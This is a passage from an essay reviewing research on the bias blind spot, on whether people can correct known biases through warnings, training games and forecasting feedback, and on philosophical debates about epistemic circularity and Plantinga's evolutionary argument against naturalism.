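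If so, most people should rate the average respondent above the midpoint of the scale, in line with what they have just read, and these ratings should vary less than self-ratings. Both predictions held. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated the average respondent above the midpoint and 50% rated themselves above it. In the second, the figures were 78% and 62%. Self-ratings varied more for every bias.

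However, the other explanations predict much the same results. If people rate others as more biased than themselves for any reason, more of the ratings of others will probably fall above the midpoint. We should also expect the difference in variation even if nobody had read anything. If a hundred people gave their own height and guessed the average height, their own heights would vary far more than their guesses, because people differ from one another and there is only one average. Mandel and colleagues did not run the more decisive experiment of changing what participants read, for example by telling some of them that a bias is common and others that it is rare.

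Another piece of evidence comes from one of the 2002 studies, in which people rated their parents as no more biased than themselves on nearly all the biases. The description of the bias would constrain those ratings less, because parents are not "people in general". But people may also think well of their parents, or give them the same benefit of the doubt they give themselves.

A more basic problem is that information about people in general is also information about the reader. If 75 out of 100 people show a bias, someone with no special knowledge of themselves should think there is a 75% chance that they show it too. A lower estimate is reasonable only if they have evidence that sets them apart. The questionnaire may explain why people rate others as biased, but it does not explain why they think they are exceptions. Introspection could explain that, if people search their thoughts, find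 no bias and take this as evidence that they are different. Both explanations could be partly right.

In the first experiment, participants read that 70–80% of people consistently rate themselves as better than average, and then said how the most accurate and objective measures would rate them. Only 19% thought these measures would rate them less favourably than they had rated themselves, while 58% expected no difference and 23% expected a more favourable rating. The 70–80% figure may not hold exactly for the tendencies they had rated, but few participants seem to have applied it to themselves.

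A consistent gap remains that is hard to justify. In the first experiment, respondents rated themselves 4.20 on average but gave the average respondent 4.73. These figures should match if people used the scale consistently, so at least one must be wrong, but the questionnaire cannot show which. Studies that compare predictions with behaviour find that people misjudge both themselves and others. Students overestimated how much they would give to a charity drive but not how much their peers would. In another study, students expected payment to affect whether their peers would donate blood, although it made no difference to their own plans. The blind spot therefore seems to come partly from failing to see one's own bias and partly from cynicism about other people.

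The blind spot also seems to persist when people rate both themselves and others. In Mandel and colleagues' first experiment, participants rated themselves and the average respondent one straight after the other, and still showed the blind spot. By contrast, the replications in *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others* found that people rated their own lives as less predictable than other people's, but the difference became much weaker or vanished when the same person rated both.

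### Whether cleverer people see themselves more clearly

In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested whether people who rate themselves as less biased than others really are. People with larger blind spots, who saw more bias in others than in themselves, were generally no less biased when they attempted the problems. People who scored higher on measures of ability and reflective thinking had slightly larger blind spots. In 2015 Irene Scopelliti and colleagues did not find the same pattern, as the blind spot had no relation to verbal SAT scores and a small negative relation to mathematical SAT scores.

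Both these studies relied on self-reported SAT scores, which may be wrong. Mandel and colleagues gave participants a short test of ability instead. In both of their experiments, people who scored higher tended to have larger blind spots, but the correlation was only 0.20, so ability accounts for about 4% of the variation in blind spot size.

The blind spot is measured by subtracting people's rating of their own bias from their rating of the average respondent's bias. Its correlation with cognitive ability came from a different rating in each experiment. In the first, people with higher ability rated themselves as less biased than other participants rated themselves, but rated the average respondent about the same. In the second, they rated themselves about the same and the average respondent as more biased. Because the pattern changed this much between two similar experiments, it is weak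 evidence that intelligence makes people blind to their biases.

Mandel and colleagues also measured six biases in the second experiment. More able participants were less biased on three of them, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. But how biased people were on those three did not explain why more able people had larger blind spots. Mandel and colleagues therefore reject the idea that people with large blind spots are simply right about themselves. I am less sure, because they estimated each person's bias from a single task, and a single answer contains a lot of random error, which makes a connection hard to detect. Their results do show that people's opinions of their own fairness are a poor guide to how fair they are. People with larger blind spots were less prone to the halo effect, the tendency to let one good quality influence judgements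 of the others. For the other five biases there was no clear relation.

### The same decisions under another name

If people miss their biases because they search their thoughts for them, they might do better by looking at the same decisions without thinking of them as their own. Begum Celiktutan and colleagues tested this in *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024). Participants rated Airbnb listings, drivers for ride services and the like. They saw relevant details, such as customers' star ratings, and irrelevant ones, such as a name suggesting the host was Black or white. Each participant then saw a summary of ratings, either their own or those of an algorithm trained on their decisions, and judged how much race, age or gender had influenced the ratings.

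Participants in one study saw more bias in an algorithm's ratings than in their own. Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* describes a version of the experiment in which the researchers showed participants their own ratings and falsely told them that an algorithm had produced them. Participants still saw more bias when they believed that the ratings were not theirs. The effect remained when participants could earn a bonus for giving the same judgement as another person who had seen the same ratings, which gave them a reason to judge as an outsider would.

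Participants saw as much bias in other participants' ratings as in an algorithm's, though they had heard nothing in particular about those participants. This suggests that news stories about biased algorithms don't explain why they saw bias in the algorithm. Participants thought race influenced an algorithm's decisions more than their own, but that relevant details such as customer reviews influenced both about equally. The people who showed the largest bias blind spots in questionnaires also saw the largest difference in bias between themselves and the algorithm, so the questionnaires seem to measure more than willingness to agree with a researcher's description.

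The experiments compare one judgement of bias with another, and the higher judgement is not necessarily more accurate. People may have been too harsh on the algorithm, as they often are on one another. But the participants who missed a bias in their own ratings had the evidence in front of them. When they believed that an algorithm had made the same ratings, they saw more bias in them and were more likely to correct them.

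## Whether people can correct a bias they know about

People who saw a bias in ratings they attributed to an algorithm were more likely to correct it. Changing a rating is easy, but changing it by the right amount takes judgement, and the third step of Hart's argument is that this judgement comes from the same mind that made the error. In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out what people need in order to correct a judgement that something irrelevant has influenced:

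- They must know that the judgement is biased.
- They must want to correct it.
- They must know the direction and size of the error.
- They must have enough control over the judgement to adjust it.

### An attractive candidate

Suppose an interviewer gives a candidate 78 out of 100. A colleague then remarks that the candidate is very attractive and that interviewers tend to overrate attractive people. If the candidate's looks added 6 points, a fair score would be 72.

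The interviewer first has to accept that the remark applies to her. Like the doctor who accepted gifts, she may not, because she remembers thinking only about the candidate's answers.

She also has to want to change the score, and she may not if she likes him. Even a strong wish to be accurate may not help much. *Reducing the causal illusion* describes an attempt to stop people from crediting a treatment with recoveries it did not cause. Paying them for correct judgements produced no conclusive improvement, perhaps because they already thought their method was right and saw no reason to change it.

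If the interviewer deducts d points, the remaining error is

6 − d.

Deducting 2 points leaves the score 4 points too high. Deducting 15 leaves it 9 points too low, which is worse than making no correction. Any deduction of less than 12 points brings the score closer to 72, so if she has the direction of the bias right, she can be quite wrong about its size and still improve the score.

If she has the direction wrong, any correction makes things worse. Perhaps she had just met an even better-looking candidate, and this one lost 6 points by comparison. His fair score would then be 84, and deducting 6 points would leave him 12 points short. Petty and Wegener (1993) found in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* that people who tried to correct for this kind of contrast moved their judgements back towards whatever had caused it. People can therefore correct in either direction,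 depending on which influence they think is at work.

Finally, the interviewer has to be able to make the change. She can write 72 instead of 78 even if the candidate still seems like a 78 to her. But if his looks led her to ask him easier questions, she can't know how he would have answered harder ones.

Wilson and Brekke reviewed studies in which researchers warned people about an influence on their judgement. In a passage that Econlib (2010) quotes, they report that some warnings removed the bias, while others led people to correct too little, too much or not at all. In the experiments they give as an example of correcting too much, people read words related to kindness and then judged a stranger. The words normally led people to rate the stranger as kinder, but people who realised that the words might be influencing them rated the stranger as less kind than they would have without the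 words.

This example is weaker than it looked in 1994. When many laboratories repeated one of the original experiments in 2018, the words had almost no effect. But overcorrection is still a practical concern. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* mentions a warning that techniques meant to make intelligence analysts less overconfident could make them underconfident.

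### Warnings that made no difference

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning what happened, how predictable it was. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, participants judged whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. Of those who knew only what the city had known beforehand, 24% thought precautions were necessary. Of those who also knew that a flood had followed, 57% thought the city had been negligent. A third group knew about the flood and received an instruction to avoid hindsight bias, and 56% of them found the city negligent.

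The third group knew which way they were likely to err, but not by how much. They probably also lacked the necessary control, because nobody can unlearn that the flood happened. In *The effects of mental contamination on the hindsight bias*, Marks and Arkes (2010) asked people in eight experiments to disregard something they had learned. Success depended on whether people confused the source of that information with the source of other things they knew. People can't remove the effect of knowing the outcome if they can't tell which part of their opinion came from it. Writing down an estimate before the flood would have avoided this problem.

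Expertise does not necessarily help either. In a problem Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and officials must choose between two programmes. One will certainly save 200 people. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In their study, 72% of participants chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same option as letting 400 people die, only 22% chose it.

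Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, gave professional philosophers a version of this problem, along with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices one. The philosophers' answers depended on the wording and order of the cases. These effects were no smaller than among other academics, even for philosophers who reported expertise on these issues. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider different ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effects.

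Knowing about biases may even do harm. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007), Yudkowsky warned that people who learn about biases may look for them mainly in arguments they dislike, which gives them an excuse to dismiss any opponent. He cited work by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who had people rate arguments about gun control and affirmative action. People rated the arguments for their own side as stronger, and this tendency was greater among those who knew more about politics. Taber and Lodge measured knowledge of politics, not of biases, so their result supports the warning only by analogy. But someone who has just learned the term "confirmation bias" could plausibly use it to dismiss opposing arguments.

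### Considering the opposite

In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston compared two instructions for judging evidence fairly. They recruited students with strong views about the death penalty and had them read about two studies, one suggesting it deters murder and the other suggesting it does not. Students given no special instructions rated the study they agreed with as more convincing and said their views had become more extreme. Students asked to be as objective and unbiased as possible did the same.

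A third group had to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if the same methods had produced the opposite result. Their views did not become more extreme. A student about to reject a study for comparing only a few states would have to consider whether that had seemed a serious fault when the result was welcome.

The question prompted students to make a second judgement they could compare with the first, so they did not have to detect a bias by introspection or estimate its size. Each student made both judgements, but the second was different enough to reveal the inconsistency. This is a counterexample to the idea that a mind cannot correct its own errors.

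The method will not help someone who gives the same biased answer to both questions. The students also answered immediately after reading the instruction, so their results do not show whether it works after a delay. *Interventions to Mitigate Bias in Social Work Decision-Making* (2019), a review of research on decisions about clients, found one study of considering the opposite, which reported no effect on the decisions. The philosophers' instruction to consider other ways of describing a case also resembled the method, but it was much vaguer because it did not require them to work out a particular alternative description and compare their answers.

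### Training with a detective game

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested whether a single training session could reduce bias in a lasting way. In two laboratory experiments in Pittsburgh, 481 people in total either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour. In the first game, the player looks for a missing neighbour and must make decisions on limited evidence. At the end of each level, the game explains the biases, shows players how biased their own decisions were, and gives them practice problems with immediate feedback.

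The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character when circumstances are responsible. The second covered anchoring, the tendency to assume that other people think as we do, and judging how likely something is by how typical it seems, as people do when they guess that Jo the engineering student is a man. The researchers tested people before training, immediately afterwards, and again online after 8 weeks in the first experiment or 12 weeks in the second. Scores for overall bias fell by the following amounts:

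| When tested | Game | Video |
|---|---:|---:|
| First experiment, immediately | 46% | 19% |
| First experiment, after 8 weeks | 35% | 20% |
| Second experiment, immediately | 32% | 26% |
| Second experiment, after 12 weeks | 24% | 19% |

The video taught people to recognise biases better than the game did. Immediately after the first experiment, viewers scored 69 out of 100 on a test of this skill, compared with 59 for the players. But the players showed less bias in their own answers, so recognising biases and avoiding them seem to be partly separate skills. The players also improved on types of confirmation bias that the game had not covered, which suggests that they had not just memorised the answers to its puzzles.

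Neither experiment included an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a later study in which some people watched an unrelated video instead of being trained. They also became less biased over eight weeks, but did not improve as much as people who had played training games. Practice on the tests therefore probably explains part of the improvement, but not all of it.

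### From the game to a business decision

A tougher test is whether people use their training when nothing reminds them of it. For *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge offered the first game to graduate business students in Paris. In a separate class with a different teacher, the students had to decide whether a racing team should compete or withdraw. The case was modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a cold night had stiffened its seals.

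In the students' version, cold weather makes the engine likely to fail. A graph of the temperatures at which engines failed shows no clear pattern on its own. Students can see that failure is almost certain at the race-day temperature only if they compare that graph with a second one, of races without failures. Someone who expects to race may stop after the first graph.

Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of the 182 who had. The effect of the training seemed to last, because students who had played more than six weeks earlier did about as well as those who had played within the previous 11 days. Students' grades and business school admissions test scores did not predict who would make the better choice.

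Students chose their own training sessions rather than being assigned at random, so better decision makers might have signed up for earlier dates. To check this, the researchers compared students who trained within a day before or after the case. Half of those who had already trained chose to race, compared with 86% of those who had not. This makes it less likely that the difference arose because better decision makers trained earlier, but the comparison included only 50 people.

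The students also wrote down their reasons. Those who had trained gave fewer arguments for racing, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07, but the researchers did not detect an increase in arguments against it. This is a little surprising, because the game teaches people to look for evidence against their own view. Sellier and colleagues acknowledge that students may have written reasons to justify a decision they had already made.

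### Forecasters who see their results

Forecasters can learn to correct their confidence without getting better at predicting which events will happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if events that she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. One way to score a forecast is to subtract 1 from the probability if the event happened, or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

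Suppose a forecaster says "90%" about 100 events, of which only 70 happen. Her average score is

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25,

so she has done no better than someone who said 50% every time. If she had said "70%" instead, she would have scored

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21.

Once she has seen her record, she knows the direction and size of her error, so she can make this improvement without learning anything more about the events.

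In 1980 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff used feedback to train people to make better probability judgements, over 11 sessions of 200 judgements each. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

Later evidence comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community, in which volunteers estimated the probability of world events. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training in probability and common biases improved forecasters' scores by 6% to 11% compared with an untrained group. The difference was consistent over four years. Because the forecasts concerned real events, the forecasters cannot have improved by learning which answers a psychologist wanted.

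However, calibration may not carry over from one subject to another. Morewedge and colleagues cite research showing that weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident when they answer general knowledge questions. Forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, and each forecast is much like the one before. Years of practice seem to teach them how far to trust their judgement about the weather, but not about other subjects.

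*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, by Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), compared master's students with analysts who had helped a European government assess dangers such as floods and terrorism. The analysts showed less confirmation bias, even on questions unrelated to national risk, which suggests that some expertise may have benefits outside its own field. However, the government might have selected people who already reasoned well, so the comparison does not show that experience made the analysts less biased.

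Both groups became less biased after a 40-minute session that combined a lecture with the racing case. The researchers tested them again on the same day and had no untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. After the session, the analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions on average.

### How well training lasts and transfers

The broadest recent evidence is *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), which found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Across the 41 studies that could be combined for the main analysis, training reduced bias by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained students.

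This is a modest improvement, and the true effect may be smaller. Every trial either had weaknesses that could have distorted its results or reported too little to rule them out, and researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished. Swaryandini and colleagues also found little evidence on whether students made better decisions outside the classroom.

It is also unclear which biases training can reduce. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, written by members of the research team for Springer Nature Communities, reports that overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback but confirmation bias hardly changed. The review also found it difficult to stop people from judging probability by how typical something seems. Yet Morewedge and colleagues reported substantial reductions in both this bias and confirmation bias. Their games may have been better than most training,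 or their tests may have been closer to what the games taught.

Korteling and colleagues looked for evidence that training lasts and carries over to other situations. Only 12 of the 52 articles they screened met their criteria. All 12 tested people at least two weeks after training, but none waited longer than 12 weeks. Only the study of the business students met their standard for transfer, which required a change in behaviour in a realistic setting outside the training. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence that training substantially improves real decisions.

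Korteling and colleagues seem to underrate the business students' results, which they describe as transfer in about 19% of the students. The 19% is the relative fall in the proportion who chose to race, from 72% to 59%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the training changed the decisions of about 13 students in every 100, and 28 of those 100 would have withdrawn even without it. Korteling and colleagues also excluded research on improving judgement in general, which leaves out much of the work on forecasting. Since their review, *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* has reported that training helped high school students avoid seeing false causes six months later, in a task with a different set-up and content from the earlier one.

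Korteling and colleagues think that evolution helps explain why training has limited effects. In their view, the brain developed mainly for perception and movement and cannot erase information it has taken in, so an irrelevant number will always have some influence on a later estimate. They suspect that training often teaches people a "trick" for a particular kind of problem and leaves the underlying process unchanged.

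That may be true, but a trick can be enough, just as the owner of the scale that reads heavy can subtract two kilograms without repairing it. A bias could then be a permanent part of the mind and still do little harm. The main difficulty is that people have to realise when to use the trick, and outside the laboratory they rarely have anything to remind them.

### Feedback and fixed procedures

Training seems to work best when people quickly find out whether they were right. A researcher on the review of 54 trials said that people tend to remember only the times they were correct, and that proper feedback could make them more accurate (University of Queensland, 2025). Such feedback requires a correct answer that someone can check, as forecasters can by looking at the weather. Philosophers have no way to look up the answer to a trolley problem, and people who choose a career may not find out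 for decades whether they chose well.

Having something specific to do also helps. The students who tried to be objective about the death penalty failed, while those who asked themselves a particular question succeeded. In the review of social work decisions, one of the two methods that reportedly worked was a nomogram, a chart for reading off a probability instead of estimating it. By contrast, CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reviewed 38 studies of bias in professional judgement and found that anti-bias training may raise awareness but does not consistently make decisions fairer.

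A specific procedure can help even people who do not know how biased they are. The risk analysts' and students' opinions about their own bias had no detectable relation to how biased their answers were, and changes in those opinions after training were unrelated to changes in the answers. People therefore do not always need to meet the first of Wilson and Brekke's conditions themselves, because whoever designs the procedure can anticipate the bias for them.

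This matters for the interviewer, who gets little useful feedback. She may learn after a year or two how well her hires are doing, but never how the people she rejected would have done, so she cannot easily discover that attractive candidates gain 6 points. She can still ask everyone the same questions and score each answer before moving on to the next, or have a colleague score written answers without seeing the candidates. A candidate's looks could not affect the colleague's scores, so the colleague would not have to estimate their effect.

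## Whether a mind can vouch for its own reliability

Every check on human thinking depends on human thinking somewhere. A colleague who scores candidates' answers without seeing the candidates cannot be swayed by their looks, but she still has to use her own judgement, as did whoever devised the procedure. The third step of Hart's argument treats this dependence as a serious defect. Philosophers have long debated the more extreme question of whether people can have good reason to trust their minds at all.

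### Asking a man whether he is honest

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought that using reason to show that reason is reliable was like asking a man whether he is honest. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains, the question is useless because an honest man and a liar would both say yes.

Philosophers call this problem epistemic circularity, a term from William Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). It means using a faculty to establish that the same faculty is reliable. Suppose a friend sees a goldfinch outside the window, and we want to know whether her eyes can be trusted. We can look for ourselves, but then we rely on our own eyes. We can take a photograph, but someone has to look at it. Even if we check many sightings and find that 97% were correct, all our evidence that eyesight is reliable comes from eyesight.

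The premises of this argument are about goldfinches and trees, so the conclusion is not one of them, as it would be in ordinary circular reasoning. But if someone kept asking why we believed the premises, we would eventually have to say that we saw the birds and that seeing is generally reliable. Alston thought it plausible that memory, introspection and reasoning have the same problem.

Alston nevertheless denied that the argument is worthless. In his view, someone who sees a goldfinch and has no reason to suspect a mistake is justified in believing it is there, without first proving that their eyes work. They can then collect many such beliefs and infer that their eyesight is reliable. If every belief first needed a justified belief about the reliability of its source, that second belief would need a third, and so on without end. But Alston accepted that the argument cannot persuade someone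 who really distrusts their senses, because that person would reject its premises too.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a later book in which Alston admitted that this offers little comfort. A fortune-teller who checked each vision in a crystal ball by consulting the ball again would compile an excellent record. According to Alston, the fortune-teller's argument from this record fails because crystal balls are unreliable, so the entries are not justified. But the fortune-teller cannot discover this from the argument, which has the same form as the one for eyesight.

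### A fuel gauge stuck on full

An example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel makes the circularity easier to see. Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. Each time she looks at it, she notes what the gauge reads and how much fuel is in the tank, but she relies on the gauge for both. After many such notes, she concludes that the gauge is always right. The gauge is in fact reliable, but Roxanne does not seem to have learned that it is.

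If a driver checks her fuel gauge only against its own readings, its record will look just as good when it is stuck on full. Patrick Bondy (2011), in *Against epistemic circularity*, makes the same point with the example of someone with a heavy cold who sniffs the milk and notices nothing sour. That person has gained no evidence that the milk is fresh, because sour milk would have smelled the same to them. Bondy concludes that epistemically circular arguments never justify their conclusions.

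Roxanne could instead dip a stick in the tank. A stuck gauge would not make her misread the stick, although she would need her eyes to read it, and a sceptic could ask how she knows that they are reliable. The third step of Hart's argument is true if it means only that every check relies on some part of the mind. To show that people cannot find a particular error, Hart would need the stronger claim that every check relies on whatever caused that error.

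Bondy's principle is a sensible rule for milk and fuel gauges, and it exposes Roxanne's mistake. But in a commentary published with the paper, Kevin Delaplante and David Alexander point out that if we applied it to everything at once, nobody would have any reason to believe the car exists. If a demon were deceiving all our senses, the world would look exactly as it does now. So if evidence counts only when things would have looked different had we been wrong, we have no evidence against the demon.

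### When someone already has doubts

Michael Bergmann, whom Bondy quotes, tried to separate harmless circularity from the harmful kind. On his account, circularity is harmless if the person has no serious doubts about the source and should not have any. Most people are in this position with their memory. They believe that it generally works because they remember it working, and Bergmann sees nothing wrong with that.

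A circular argument for a source's reliability fails if the person already doubts the source, or should. Bergmann imagines a juror who is unsure whether a witness, Hank, is trustworthy. When another juror reports that Hank claims to be trustworthy, the first declares the matter settled. This is foolish because the doubt about Hank also applies to what Hank says about himself.

Bondy replies that Hank's claim would be just as useless to a juror who had never doubted him. He also finds it odd that a sceptic could gain justified beliefs about his senses only by becoming less reflective. Delaplante and Alexander answer with another case, in which a stranger asks Hank for directions and Hank says he is bad at giving them. The stranger should now trust the directions less, so what Hank says about himself can be evidence. They suggest that, for consistency, a claim to be good at directions might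 also be evidence.

A person's admission that they are unreliable can be much stronger evidence than their claim to be reliable. Suppose that 90% of people who are good at directions say they are good, as do 80% of people who are bad at them, and that everyone else says they are bad. Hearing "I'm good at directions" multiplies the odds that the speaker is good by 90/80, or about 1.1, which is a very small change. Hearing "I'm bad at directions" multiplies the odds by 10/20, which halves them.

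Hank can also unintentionally show the jurors that he is unreliable, for example by saying that he was at home at nine and later saying that he was at the cinema until ten. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* defends using a source's own testimony in this way to criticise its reliability. *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?* (2014) also argues, with qualifications, that there is nothing especially wrong with using a questionable source to assess its own reliability. The students who asked themselves how they would have judged a death penalty study with the opposite result did something similar, since they compared two of their own judgements and found that these did not match.

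Checking beliefs against one another reveals only errors that produce contradictions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alvin Goldman has pointed out that randomly faulty eyesight would give people many inconsistent beliefs, so they would notice it. Systematically faulty eyesight might leave their beliefs consistent, just as a scale that always reads two kilograms too high gives readings that agree with one another.

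### Plantinga's argument against naturalism

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argues that some people should doubt all their faculties because of what they believe about evolution. Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, accepts that humans may well have evolved. His target is the combination of evolution with naturalism, which he defines as the belief that there is no God or anything like God. The argument runs:

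1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that human faculties are reliable is low, or nobody can tell what it is.
2. Someone who accepts both and realises this has a reason to stop trusting their faculties.
3. Nothing can remove that reason, because any argument for trusting their faculties would have to use them.
4. They therefore have a reason to give up everything they believe, including naturalism and evolution.

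Plantinga calls a faculty "reliable" if the great majority of the beliefs it produces are true. His third premise closely resembles the third step of Hart's argument, but he uses it to support a much broader conclusion.

He supports the first premise by arguing that natural selection acts on beliefs only through their effects on behaviour. Beliefs might have no effect on behaviour, or might affect it only as physical events in the brain, regardless of what they are about. In either case, selection could not favour true beliefs over false ones. Beliefs might also cause harmful behaviour, and then their survival would not be evidence that they were true.

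The remaining possibility is the common-sense one, that people's beliefs guide their behaviour and usually help them. Plantinga replies that behaviour depends on desires as well as beliefs. He imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who meets a hungry tiger and survives by running away, whatever his reason for running. Paul might want to live and think the tiger will eat him. But he might also want to be eaten, think this tiger is unlikely to eat him, and run off to look for a better one. Or he might think the tiger is a friendly cat and that the best way to pet it is to run away from it.

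### A thousand beliefs

In his 2011 book *Where the Conflict Really Lies*, Plantinga put a number on the problem. Suppose a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs, each as likely to be false as true, and its faculties count as reliable if at least three quarters of the beliefs are true. The chance of this is the same as the chance of getting at least 750 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin:

(number of sequences with at least 750 heads) / 2¹⁰⁰⁰ < 10⁻⁵⁸.

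With only 100 beliefs, the chance is still about 3 in 10 million.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the beliefs being independent. In practice, many beliefs come from the same faculty, and someone with good eyesight will be right about most of what they see. Suppose the 1,000 beliefs come from ten faculties, each responsible for 100 beliefs that are either all true or all false. Each faculty is still as likely to be bad as good. At least 750 beliefs will be true if eight or more faculties are good, and the chance of that is

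(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 5.5%.

This is still low, but it is no longer a practical impossibility.

The assumption that each belief is as likely to be false as true matters even more. If each of 1,000 independent beliefs had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that at least 750 were true would be over 99.9%. The calculation therefore adds little to Plantinga's case, because its result depends almost entirely on the probability he gives to a single belief.

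Fitelson and Sober (1998) had already criticised Plantinga's reasoning about that probability in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*. Plantinga drew on a remark by the philosopher Patricia Churchland that selection favours whatever behaviour helps an animal survive, whether or not the beliefs behind it are true. Fitelson and Sober reply that true beliefs could still be more likely to evolve. They compare this to a barometer, which tells someone nothing about rain if they already know a storm is approaching. For anyone else, a low reading is evidence of rain.

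Suppose 100 animals have a true belief about where predators hide and 100 have a false one. Of those with the true belief, 90 behave in a way that keeps them alive, compared with 30 of the others. Selection preserves all 120 regardless of what they believe, yet 90 of them, or 75%, have the true belief.

Plantinga could answer that false beliefs lead to helpful behaviour just as often as true ones, as the story of Paul is meant to suggest. But selection can act only on variants that occur. Fitelson and Sober point out that zebras did not evolve machine guns to use against lions, however useful these would have been, because no zebra ever had one. Plantinga would have to show that systems of false but useful beliefs were available to our ancestors, not just that he can imagine them.

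Maarten Boudry and Michael Vlerick make a related objection in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth* (2014). They argue that Plantinga neglects how selection builds on what is already there. Paul's strange beliefs get him away from one tiger, but he also has to deal with fires, cliffs and crocodiles. If he wants to die, he needs a new mistake to save him from each. A man who wants to live and can recognise danger doesn't need these mistakes, and he can use what he learns about one danger when he meets another.

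### Reliable about some things and not others

Fitelson and Sober also object to asking whether human faculties are reliable in general. People judge some things well and others badly, and their reliability on many more is unknown. They say evolution could well have made people good at practical matters that affect survival and less good at philosophy, theology and theoretical science. They ask whether Plantinga's alternative, that God made people in his image as knowers, predicts this unevenness or the systematic errors that psychologists report.

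John Wilkins and Paul Griffiths defend a similar view in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments in Three Domains* (2013). They argue that evolution gives us reason to trust a kind of belief if such beliefs helped our ancestors because they were true. This is plausible for everyday beliefs, such as where the fruit is or how deep the river is, but they do not think it holds for religious beliefs. Selection did not act directly on beliefs about atoms either, but Wilkins and Griffiths think people can support scientific beliefs indirectly, using methods they can defend on everyday grounds. For example, someone can test a physicist's theory by reading a number off a dial.

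The evidence for error management limits how much this argument can show. Even in practical matters, selection may favour useful distortions, such as hearing an approaching object as nearer than it is. But the listener is still right that something is coming and roughly where it is coming from.

Even if Plantinga's first premise were true, the second would not automatically follow. Fitelson and Sober give the example of drawing the seven of diamonds from a pack of cards. The chance of this was 1 in 52, but someone with good evidence that the pack was normal should not conclude that it was abnormal. Similarly, people may have reasons to trust their faculties besides what evolution would lead them to expect. Not knowing a probability is no reason for doubt either. Few people could say how probable special relativity is given that birds fly, but they need not doubt special relativity because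 of this. Fitelson and Sober add that someone who gives up the claim that 90% of their beliefs are true might still reasonably think that half of them are.

Plantinga compares the evolutionary naturalist to someone who learns that they have taken a drug that destroys most people's ability to reason. Feeling fine would be little reassurance, because the drug might have caused that feeling too. This is a good example of Bergmann's harmful kind of circularity. But we would know about the drug's effects because people with working minds had seen them in others. Nobody has compared evolved minds with another kind and found that the evolved ones were mostly wrong. Plantinga has to establish that by argument, and his argument depends on the disputed probability.

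### Doubting everything and doubting something

People often object that sweeping distrust of human reason undermines itself. If human brains are too flawed to trust, that conclusion is untrustworthy too, because people reached it with human brains.

Total distrust of human reason undermines itself, but this does not show that human reason is reliable. Suppose a repair manual contains the sentence "Nothing in this manual is reliable". A reader who believed the sentence on the manual's authority would have to stop trusting the manual, and would then have no reason to believe the sentence. But the reader would not have gained any new reason to trust the manual.

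If the claim in the manual is instead that the measurements in chapter 3 are too large, a reader can believe it without contradiction and could even confirm it with a tape measure. Claims about particular biases are similar. A person can use arithmetic and a calendar to conclude that people underestimate how long building work takes, and that conclusion gives no reason to doubt arithmetic or calendars.

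In *Irrelevant Influences* (2018), the philosopher Katia Vavova argues that people should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of whatever is in question, to think they are mistaken. One of her examples is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who studied at Oxford and accepted a distinction between statements that are true by their meaning alone and statements whose truth depends on facts about the world. Many philosophers at Harvard rejected the distinction, and Cohen realised that he would probably have rejected it too if he had studied there.

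This shows that where Cohen studied influenced what he believed, but not that Oxford was wrong. If he also knew that philosophers at the two universities were equally able and had considered the same arguments, he would have a reason to be less confident even before deciding who was right about the distinction.

In a related argument about evolution and morality, Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014) distinguishes having good reason to think that one is mistaken from lacking an independent reason to think that one is not. If people had to abandon every belief they could not support independently, they would also have to abandon beliefs based on sight and memory, regardless of any facts about evolution.

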